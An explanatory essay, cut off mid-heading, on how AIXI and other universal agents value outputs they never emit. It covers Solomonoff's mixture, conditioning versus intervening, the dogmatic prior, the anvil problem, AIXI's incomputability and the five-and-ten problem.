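# How AIXI and Other Universal Agents Evaluate Their Own Alternative Outputs

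## What it means to ask what another output would bring

Universal agents are idealised decision-makers that start without knowledge of any particular world and plan over every world that a computer program could describe. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of a general intelligent agent. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it. Researchers use it as a standard to state exactly what a rational learner would do and to find where that idea fails.

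An agent emits one output at a time. To justify that output, it needs claims of the form "if the output were b, this would follow". For every b except the one it emits, the condition never comes true, so no later observation checks the claim directly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can work out what any sequence of presses would yield because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to improve. Her action is one more fact about that world, and since only one action ever happens, it is unclear what it means for her to choose a better one. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. AIXI is dualistic, and much of the later theory tries to extend its mathematics to embedded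 agents.

### Outputs, percepts and value

The agent and the world interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent emits an output $a_t$ (many papers say "action") and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h$ is the sequence of outputs and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each output after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ of each percept after a history and an output. In the agent model of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the environment's probabilities are always conditional on the outputs, so an environment specifies how likely a percept is given an output, but not how likely the output is.

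A policy and an environment together yield a single probability distribution over whole histories. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a distribution a universe, $\lambda$. It has an agent part, $\lambda(a \mid h)$, and an environment part, $\lambda(e \mid h, a)$, and it covers the agent and everything else, including other agents. An environment specifies probabilities for what follows output b even if no agent ever emits b, but a universe in which b has probability zero does not.

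Agents of this kind maximise expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$ is

$$V(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as a reward now. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only keeps the scale tidy: a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of exactly 1. The value of a single output after a history is then

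$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big((1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V(hae) \,\big|\, h, a\big)$$

The agent compares these numbers across outputs and emits the output with the highest one. The difficulty is all in the expectation, which requires probabilities for the percept that follows $a$, even when the agent will never emit $a$.

### Solomonoff's mixture

An agent that does not know its world needs beliefs to start from. Ray Solomonoff's answer, from the 1960s, was to use every program at once. Take a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips as input. Define $M(x)$ as the probability that what it prints begins with the string $x$. A given program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

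$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

with the sum running over the minimal programs that print $x$ and perhaps more. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much, but it counts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, connects the formula to two old maxims, Occam's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to discard none that fits the data. There is an equivalent form, which Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, sets beside it: $M$ is a weighted average of probability distributions $\nu$, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes the thing in question. A string of a million ones has a very short description. A random string of the same length has none much shorter than itself.

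A program may print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than one. For example, the next symbol might be a zero with probability 0.5 and a one with probability 0.3, leaving a 0.2 probability that no symbol follows. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows such gaps, so that $\nu(x) \ge \sum_b \nu(xb)$. In an ordinary probability measure, the two sides are equal for every $x$.

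The other term, "lower semicomputable", describes a function that a computer can approximate from below. No program computes $M$ exactly, but one can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, though no one knows at any stage how much remains to be added. Solomonoff's mixture averages over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and is itself one of them.

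*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines two ways to give this mixture to an agent. In the environment mixture $\xi$, each program reads the agent's outputs as they arrive and prints only percepts, so the mixture does not assign probabilities to outputs. AIXI plans with this mixture and treats its outputs as free inputs. In the joint mixture $\rho$, each program prints the whole interleaved sequence of outputs and percepts, so the mixture predicts outputs too. The joint mixture therefore includes a self-model, $\zeta(a \mid h) = \rho(a \mid h)$, which predicts what the agent itself will do.

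The two mixtures also learn differently. An agent with an environment mixture revises its weights once per step, when the percept arrives, and multiplies the weight of each environment by $\nu(e \mid h,a)/\xi(e \mid h,a)$. With a joint mixture it makes the same kind of revision for the percept and an earlier one for the output:

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

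Universes that made the output likely gain weight and the others lose it. The agent's own output has become evidence about where it is.

### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely and cares only about the next reward. In universe 1 the agent emits output a with probability 0.9, and the base reward is 0.9. In universe 2 it emits a with probability 0.1, and the base reward is 0. Output b adds 0.1 to the base reward in either universe. What is each output worth?

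One method is to condition on the output, updating on it like any other evidence. Under the mixture, output a has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The weight of universe 1 after a is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and by the same calculation its weight after b is 0.1. The other method is to intervene, setting the output from outside so that it changes only what it causes. The weights then stay at 0.5 each.

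| Method and output | Weight of universe 1 | Weight of universe 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 |
| Condition on b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Intervene with a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 |
| Intervene with b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |

Conditioning favours $a$ by a wide margin and intervening favours $b$. Both methods use the same rewards and the same two universes, and differ only in the weights. Even a fairly weak correlation can make them disagree. If the agent emits $a$ with probability $p$ in universe 1 and $1-p$ in universe 2, conditioning gives $a$ the value $0.9p$ and $b$ the value $0.9(1-p) + 0.1$, so it favours $a$ when $p$ exceeds 5/9. At $p = 0.5$ the output carries no information about which universe is real, and the two methods agree exactly. The first percept would end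 the disagreement by revealing the real universe, since the four possible rewards (0.9, 1.0, 0 and 0.1) are all different, but the agent has to emit its output before receiving it.

Meulemans and colleagues use a simpler example with the same structure to show that the two kinds of mixture differ. In one universe, the agent emits output $a_0$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and, independently, the percept is $e_0$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. In the other, both probabilities are $\varepsilon$. The output does not influence the percept in either universe. With equal prior weights, conditioning on $a_0$ gives $e_0$ a probability of $1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.82 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Splitting each universe into an agent part and an environment part, then averaging the environment parts with the prior weights, gives $e_0$ a probability of one half.

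Philosophers call the rule of conditioning on an output evidential decision theory, and the rule of intervening on it causal decision theory. The argument for conditioning is that outputs sometimes carry useful information. If another agent in the world runs the same program, its output will match, and an agent that ignores the match will predict badly. Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on conditioning partly because taking such matches into account lets agents cooperate in ways the causal rule does not, and partly because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

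The argument against conditioning is that, as the table shows, nothing the agent emits can change the base reward, so an agent that picks a gives up 0.1 in either universe. A second weakness has less to do with causation. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 describe an agent that emits a often in one universe and seldom in the other. An agent that reliably emits whatever has the highest conditional value would emit a in both, and its output would then carry no information about which universe it is in. The value of 0.81 therefore rests on a description of the agent that becomes false when the agent acts on it. Better hypotheses about the agent might preserve a real correlation, for instance with a copy, so this doesn't refute conditioning in general, but conditional values are only as good as the agent's hypotheses about itself. Over many steps, each rule also needs an assumption about later outputs.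 *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works this out in detail.

### What a learner comes to predict correctly

Experience largely corrects bad hypotheses. The central result here is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which relies on the notion of dominance. A distribution $\rho$ dominates a distribution $\upsilon$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $\rho(x) \ge c\,\upsilon(x)$ for every finite history $x$. A mixture dominates each of its members, with the member's prior weight as the constant. An agent's mixture has a grain of truth when it dominates the process that actually generates the agent's history.

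In the version that Meulemans and colleagues state for universes, the theorem assumes that $\rho$ has a grain of truth with respect to the true universe $\upsilon$. Then, with probability one under $\upsilon$, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\upsilon$ give to any future event, conditional on the history so far, shrinks to zero as the history grows. The result covers the entire future, not just the next symbol. It also does not require the future to resemble the past, so the world may contain other agents that are still learning.

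The reason is that bad predictions lower the ratio of $\rho(x)$ to $\upsilon(x)$, and dominance keeps that ratio from falling below $c$, which limits the total error. Hutter shows that when Solomonoff's mixture predicts binary sequences from a computable distribution $\mu$, its expected squared errors, summed over all time, come to at most about $0.35 \times K(\mu)$, plus a constant. If the true process has a description of 1,000 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the mixture is off by 0.1 or more on fewer than 35,000 steps in expectation. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that convergence this strong essentially requires absolute continuity, a condition slightly weaker than dominance, under which any event the learner gives probability zero must have a true probability of zero.

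But the theorem's guarantee holds only "with probability one under $\upsilon$", so it covers only histories that the true universe produces, which contain only the outputs that the agent really emits. It applies to on-policy prediction, along those histories, and gives no guarantee for off-policy prediction of what would follow some other output. In Hutter's account of how the environment mixture converges, the outputs are "pure spectators", since the same argument holds for any outputs, provided that they are the ones that occurred.

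An agent can predict every percept correctly and still learn nothing about an output it never emits. For example, an agent knows that output a always yields a reward of 0.6 and that output b yields either 1 every time or 0 every time. It gives each possibility for b a weight of one half. As long as it emits a, both hypotheses predict every percept equally well, so the weights don't change. After a million steps, all its predictions have come true and the theorem holds, but its estimate for b is still 0.5, although the correct value is either 1 or 0.

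An agent that plans ahead will try b only if $\gamma$ is above one third, because one trial of b followed by the better output has value $0.5(1-\gamma) + 0.8\gamma$, compared with 0.6 for always emitting a. With a smaller $\gamma$, the agent emits a forever. If b's reward is 1, it then loses 0.4 at every step and never sees evidence of the loss.

The same limit applies to values. Leike proves that two values never differ by more than the underlying predictions do, so an agent whose predictions converge also learns the value of its own policy. It does not learn the value of unused outputs this way.

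An agent can also learn about outputs it rarely emits. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) includes a lemma on "almost on-policy" prediction. The lemma shows that if an agent imitates another policy with a probability above some fixed positive level on infinitely many steps, its predictions about that policy also converge to the truth on those steps. An agent that kept a one per cent chance of emitting b would therefore learn about b. The lemma does not cover an agent that always emits the output with the highest value, because that agent has no chance of emitting any other.

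### Three demands

An account of what other outputs would bring should at least give every available output a value, and conditioning can fail to do this. The probability of a percept given an output is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the output, so if an agent is certain that it will not emit b, the ratio is zero over zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as the ordinary result of self-knowledge, because an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can come to know its own behaviour, and can then no longer compute what the alternatives are worth. Intervening does not solve this given only a list of universes, because it needs a prediction for b from each universe, whereas conditioning needs only one universe in the mixture that allows b.

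Meulemans and colleagues handle the problem by assuming that the mixture gives every history a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. They point out that including a single universe of uniformly random symbols is enough to guarantee this. Every conditional value then exists. But if the random universe is the only one that allows b, conditioning on b eliminates every other universe and raises the random universe's weight to one, however small it was before. The agent then values b as if pure noise would follow.

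The second requirement is therefore that the values be correct. Giving every finite sequence positive probability does not ensure this, even on-policy. A predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip meets that condition, yet it will keep predicting one half for a coin that lands heads two times in three. For a dualistic agent, the meaning of "correct" is at least clear, because the true environment specifies how it would respond to b whether or not anyone emits b. For an embedded agent in a universe where b has probability zero, the distribution over histories does not specify what would follow b. Any claim that a value for b is correct must then rely on something else, such as a causal law or the behaviour of similar agents.

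The third requirement is that the agent can be among its own hypotheses. Otherwise, the joint mixture may lack a grain of truth, and correct prediction is no longer guaranteed even for the history that occurs. Solomonoff's mixture does not meet this requirement for AIXI because its hypotheses are lower semicomputable and AIXI is not, so worlds that contain AIXI agents fall outside the class. Adding the missing policy by hand is not enough, because the new hypothesis changes the mixture, which can change the best policy, and the agent may then no longer follow the policy that was added. Building a class that contains the policy the agent actually follows takes special constructions, such as reflective oracles.

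The demands also conflict. If an agent's joint mixture has a grain of truth, its self-model converges to its actual policy. If that policy always emits a, the probability of b approaches zero. The conditional value of b is then a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero, and the convergence theorem does not constrain that ratio.

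## AIXI: outputs as free inputs to the environment

AIXI settles the question of alternative outputs by stipulation. Every output is an input that the agent may set freely, and the world is a program that receives the input and returns a percept. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the output at step $k$ is

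$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine that runs the program $q$ and feeds it the outputs.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that would print these percepts if it received these outputs, weighting each program of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$. This sum is the environment mixture $\xi$, written in terms of programs. The bracket in the middle is the total reward still to come. The chain on the left alternates between a maximum over the agent's possible outputs and a weighted sum over the percepts the environment could return.

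### Alternating maximum and expectation

A small example shows why the order matters. The agent has two steps left, and a coin lies under a cup. Two programs fit the history, one in which the coin shows heads (weight 0.6) and one in which it shows tails (weight 0.4). At the first step, the agent can peek at the coin for no reward, or wait, which gives a reward of 0.2 but reveals nothing. At the second step, it guesses heads or tails and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct.

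AIXI calculates backwards from the end. After a peek, only one program still fits, and the best second output earns 1 whichever program that is, so peeking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. After waiting, both programs still fit, so naming heads is worth 0.6 and naming tails 0.4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and AIXI peeks. If the second maximum were outside the first sum, the agent would have to choose heads or tails before seeing the coin. Peeking would then be worth only 0.6, and the agent would wait.

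AIXI needs no separate rule for learning. Programs that print the wrong percept drop out of the inner sum, and information is valuable because the agent can use it to choose later actions. The discounted version works the same way, with a weight on each reward. By using an inner maximum for each future step, both versions assume that the agent will still be choosing then, and choosing well, which causes problems later.

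### Percepts on one channel, outputs on another

Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two one-way tapes. The agent writes its output on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment receives the agent's outputs as input and does not compute them itself.

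The mathematical object that matches this picture is a chronological semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ when it receives the outputs $a_1 \ldots a_t$. "Chronological" means that percepts never depend on outputs that come after them. As before, "semimeasure" allows some probability to go missing. The double bar is there because this is not an ordinary conditional probability. There is no joint distribution over outputs and percepts behind it, so nobody ever divides by the probability of an output. The prediction for the next percept is

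$$\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{1:t-1}\,\|\,a_{1:t-1})}$$

and the denominator does not contain $a_t$ at all. It is the probability of the percepts that have already arrived. The universal mixture gives every finite sequence of percepts a positive probability, since pure noise is one of its environments. The ratio for $\xi$ therefore exists for every output, including outputs that AIXI is certain not to emit. Nor does setting the output to b expel any environment from the mixture, whereas conditioning on a very unlikely b can leave the noise in sole possession.

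Treating outputs as free inputs means that $\xi$ is no longer a probability assignment over whole histories. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it breaks the semimeasure rule at every output position. Suppose the percepts so far have probability 0.5 and two outputs are available. Appending either output leaves the probability at 0.5, so the two continuations sum to 1, but a semimeasure allows at most 0.5. The function $\xi$ also cannot express how likely the agent is to emit the output $a$. Hutter's 2009 survey lists an alternative that nobody had worked out, which is to treat the outputs as random variables too and condition on them.

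AIXI assigns no probability to its outputs, so it changes the weights of its environments only when a percept arrives. In the example with two universes, it keeps the environment part of each and leaves out the agent parts, the figures 0.9 and 0.1. It therefore gets the same values as intervening did, and it emits b.

AIXI can still learn that some other process matches it. Suppose a copy of the agent sits elsewhere, and each percept shows the copy's latest output. An environment that echoes AIXI's output fits the data perfectly, and if AIXI gave this environment most of the weight, it would plan as though its output determined the copy's. But if both agents have only ever output the symbol *a*, an environment that always returns *a* fits equally well. AIXI's prediction for what follows *b* then depends on which of the two environments started with more weight.

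### Untried outputs and the dogmatic prior

AIXI therefore assigns values to outputs it has never tried, but nothing guarantees that these values are correct. Any agent would face some of this difficulty. Hutter describes two environments in which the first output determines all later rewards. In one, output 1 leads to a reward of 1 forever and output 0 to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. No agent does well in both, because it must choose its first output before it has any evidence and cannot undo that choice.

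Even without traps, outputs make learning much harder. In a second example of Hutter's, exactly one of $N$ outputs earns a reward, and an agent can find it only by trying them. Any agent may fail $N-1$ times first, a number that grows like $2^{K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the environment in bits. A Solomonoff predictor that only watches a deterministic sequence makes a number of errors at most proportional to $K$. For 20 bits, the agent may fail about a million times, compared with a few dozen errors for the predictor.

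AIXI has a further problem of its own. Universal Turing machines differ in which programs they make short, so the prior depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter show how badly this can turn out. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any small number $\varepsilon$. They construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent's outputs agree with $\pi$. From the first departure onwards, $\nu$ pays 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior is the mixture

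$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is a legitimate universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to every percept, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these are about 0.952 and 0.048. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value in the mixture is at most 0.048. Following $\pi$ has the same value in the mixture as under $\xi$. If that value is 0.3, AIXI follows $\pi$, even if the other output would actually earn 1 at every step. It departs only when the value of following $\pi$ falls to about 0.05, because it then has little reward to lose.

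The agent otherwise learns normally. It keeps revising its beliefs inside $\xi$, its predictions along its own history converge to the truth, and it learns the value of $\pi$ accurately. It keeps its belief in hell because it never outputs an action that would test it. A single departure from $\pi$ followed by any positive reward would refute $\nu$.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to sequence prediction, where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogma follows $\pi$ and earns an average of one third per bit, less than the half that random guessing would earn. An agent that cares only about the next reward stops following $\pi$ at a step where it expects $\pi$ to be wrong, because following $\pi$ there would earn it almost no reward. It tries the other bit, earns 1 and refutes the dogma. The long-sighted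 agent keeps following $\pi$ because it also cares about later rewards.

A prior's strangeness can be measured by the number of extra bits a program needs when it moves from one universal machine to another. Moving an ordinary program to the dogmatic machine takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or 5 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Five extra bits cause a passive predictor to make only a handful of additional errors, but they can cause AIXI a permanent loss. The measure is not symmetric, since describing the dogmatic machine on an ordinary one also takes a description of $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but no accepted definition of a natural machine exists. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine only moves the question to the choice of that reference.

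They give a second bad prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. The machine first reads $m$ random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's $m$ outputs. Under this prior, the percepts do not depend on the outputs. The outputs are still free inputs, and each has a well-defined value, but these values are all equal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior requires an odder machine than the first, since its shortest program must be more than $m$ bits long.

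These constructions also undermined earlier arguments for AIXI's optimality. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two policies must give different outputs after some history. Some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's output at that point and reward 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse there. The hope that AIXI would eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment also failed, and Meulemans and colleagues cite the dogmatic prior as a notable counterexample.

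This failure comes from the prior and the lack of exploration, not from the free outputs. The true environment determines what would follow a departure from $\pi$, and AIXI's mixture contains environments that predict it correctly. Leike and Hutter note that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to outputs can be made to fail in the same way if its weights can be chosen freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a twin that matches it along $\pi$ and leads to hell elsewhere, and gives the twin much more weight. In worlds where the agent can always return to any state, however, no mistake is permanent, and the Bayesian agent converges to the best behaviour provided that it looks further and further ahead.

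Exploration is the usual remedy. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy for it for a time. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about one draw in 21 would come from outside the dogma. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayesian planner. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, whichever universal machine defines the prior. But Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp must take exploratory steps that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They add that an agent can even bring its average shortfall to zero by walking into a trap, where the best policy is simple and the rewards are low.

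### The anvil

Another objection is to the assumption that the agent will always be there to choose. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist whose policy the environment cannot overwrite. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that an AIXI with a physical body could learn to predict a sensor pointed at its own memory cells, but would have no hypothesis on which its future outputs depend on those cells. It would therefore stay confident that damage to them could not corrupt its memory, and might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happened.

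AIXI can represent an end to its percepts, so part of this is too strong. The probability missing from a semimeasure can be read as the chance that no further percept comes. Leike and Hutter mention death as one possible interpretation of the missing probability, but regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) develops this interpretation and proves that, for a value-maximising agent, missing probability is equivalent to a transition into a death state with reward 0 forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the interpretation as established.

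An agent with this representation does not necessarily avoid death, though. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome because its reward is 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward received in life, those rewards lie between −1 and 0, while the reward for death stays at 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent that knows its environment will then seek death. In a world that never ends, the same subtraction would not change any choice. Survival also shifts the weights an agent gives to possible environments. If b is harmless in one environment and carries a 10 per cent risk of death per use in another, then after 20 uses and 20 percepts, the weight of the harmless environment relative to the risky one has grown by a factor of about 8. This happens to every surviving agent, whatever the true risk.

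The objection is stronger when the damage leaves the agent running. Suppose a lamp shows left or right at each step, and the matching output gives a reward of 0.8. At the first step the agent may instead emit b, which gives a reward of 1 once but damages the hardware, so that every later output is left or right with equal probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, matching the lamp at every step has a value of 0.8. AIXI's inner maxima select the matching output at every step after b too, so without any evidence of damage AIXI values b at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and chooses it. The true value of b is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

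In Bensinger's text, which is partly a dialogue, a character called Xia thinks that the right rewards would be enough to prevent this. Since punishment after the blow comes too late, Xia would lower AIXI's rewards a little as it begins to lift the anvil, and reward it for moving away from a volcano. Hutter had already discussed a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good, with too little time to learn to recharge. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, and he compared the options with animal reflexes and a protected childhood. Such precautions are sensible for any learner, since even an agent that knows it has a body may not know what an anvil would do until it has seen something similar. To that extent, dropping the anvil is another untried output whose value the agent estimates from poor information. AIXI's particular problem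 is that it might keep misreading the evidence even after receiving it.

Cole Wyeth's reply addresses that part, and it depends on a gap in AIXI's definition. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward determines its outputs only on histories that it can produce itself. If engineers tamper with the hardware, the history comes to contain outputs that AIXI would not have chosen, and the definition does not settle how the agent continues. The usual extension keeps the emitted outputs in the history and plans from there. Wyeth's alternative replaces them with the outputs that AIXI would have emitted at each earlier step, which it recomputes from the percepts alone.

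In the lamp example, the two extensions lead AIXI to opposite conclusions. Suppose engineers harmlessly disturb the hardware for ten steps, so that the emitted outputs are coin flips. AIXI's mixture contains an environment with "broken controls", which replaces each output it receives during the disturbance with a random one. If the history records the emitted outputs, the environment with working controls predicts every reward with certainty, while the one with broken controls gives each reward a probability of one half. Ten steps therefore shift the odds against broken controls by a factor of 1,024. If the history records the recomputed outputs, it shows a correct match at every step but a reward of 0 at about half of them. The first 0 rules out working controls. AIXI can then infer that interference with a certain box disrupts its control over the world, and that an anvil would probably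 end that control permanently.

Wyeth also proves a general version. When some computable process alters the outputs, the modified agent's percepts have the same probabilities as those of an undisturbed AIXI whose environment includes the alteration, so the agent handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of an environment. The reply depends, however, on somebody arranging harmless damage before the fatal kind. A real machine also only approximates AIXI, so its emitted outputs would differ from the ideal ones even if nobody had touched it. And the modified agent learns that a body matters by treating damage as a fault in the controls, without representing its own choice as something that the box computes. A different prior could make AIXI more careful with anvils, but no prior over these environments would let it model its own choosing as part of the world, because it treats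 its outputs as free inputs to the environment.

### Harder to compute than its own hypotheses

To model its own choosing, an agent would need a hypothesis that computes what it computes, and AIXI has no such hypothesis. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures the gap between AIXI and the environments it uses as hypotheses with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how incomputable they are. AIXI's environments are lower semicomputable, or $\Sigma^0_1$, which means a program can approximate their probabilities from below. At $\Delta^0_2$, or limit computable, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but the guesses may rise and fall on the way, and nothing signals when they have settled. At $\Delta^0_3$, a program can do even that only with an oracle that reveals which programs halt.

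The table shows the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter prove for agents with discounted rewards and no final step.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment, which never stops | $\Delta^0_2$ | computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, iterative value | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

AIXI is harder to compute than its environments, for two reasons. First, it predicts the next percept by dividing one probability by another. The approximations to both probabilities only increase, but their ratio can rise or fall, which places prediction at $\Delta^0_2$ in the arithmetical hierarchy. Second, choosing the best output exactly requires deciding whether two outputs have equal values, which adds another level. An agent that accepts any output within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this additional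 level.

The last two rows differ because some programs stop. The recursive value counts every reward the agent receives. The iterative value, which Hutter originally used to define AIXI for an infinite horizon, counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose output a gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while b gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. The iterative value of a is 0, so the agent picks b and receives 0.01 instead of 1. The recursive value avoids this mistake and is easier to compute.

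The proof that no version of AIXI is computable also depends on an output that the agent does not emit. Suppose AIXI's policy were computable. Then a computable environment $\mu$ could run the same policy internally, give reward 0 as long as the agent's output matched it, and give reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. AIXI would receive no reward in this environment, and its estimate of its future reward would converge to 0, because estimates along the agent's own history converge to the truth. But $\mu$ has some prior weight $w$, and since it predicts every percept with certainty, its weight never falls below $w$. Under $\mu$, deviating from the policy yields reward 1 forever, so AIXI must value deviating at $w$ or more. Once its estimate for its present policy drops below $w$, it must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that $\mu$ computes AIXI's policy correctly.

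So AIXI, and any world that contains it, lies outside the class of environments it plans over, because searching the whole class is harder than running any single member. Limiting computation does not obviously solve this. Hutter's bounded agent, AIXI*tl*, considers policies of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, but doing so takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, far more than any of those policies is allowed.

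AIXI treats its outputs as free inputs to the environment, so it needs no hypothesis about where they come from. If the rest of the world is computable, the convergence results hold. They no longer apply if the world contains a second AIXI, because each agent then faces an environment outside its mixture. In his 2009 survey, Hutter asks whether any interesting class of environments contains the agent that plans over it, and suggests that a satisfactory solution to this grain of truth problem would deserve a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

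## Agents that reason from their own source code: the five-and-ten problem

None of AIXI's hypotheses computes AIXI's own choices. An agent at the opposite extreme has the complete and correct source code of both itself and the world. It is uncertain only about what the two programs compute, and it can try to settle that by proof. It searches for a proof of the payoff that would follow from each possible output, then emits the output with the highest proven payoff.

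Reading its own code can help an agent a great deal. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave an open box holding 1,000. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) writes the predictor as a second call to the agent's program. UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance. The agent can prove from the world's code that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, without being told that the predictor runs a copy of it. AIXI could learn of such a link only from experience.

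The same method can fail on the five-and-ten problem, a far easier choice. An agent that cares only about money must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the mistake informally. The agent knows that it maximises money, so when it supposes that it will take the five, it infers that five must be the larger sum, and takes the five. Hardly anyone would make this mistake, but a valid formal argument has much the same structure.

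Demski and Garrabrant set it out as two short programs. The world $U$ returns 5 if the agent $A$ returns 5, and 10 if $A$ returns 10. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of any sentence of the form

$$(A=5 \to U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10 \to U=y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. (Each program can refer to the other's text, and to its own, by a standard technique called quining.) One would expect the search to fail, since the five really is worth less. Given enough time, it always succeeds.

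### A false "if" and Löb's theorem

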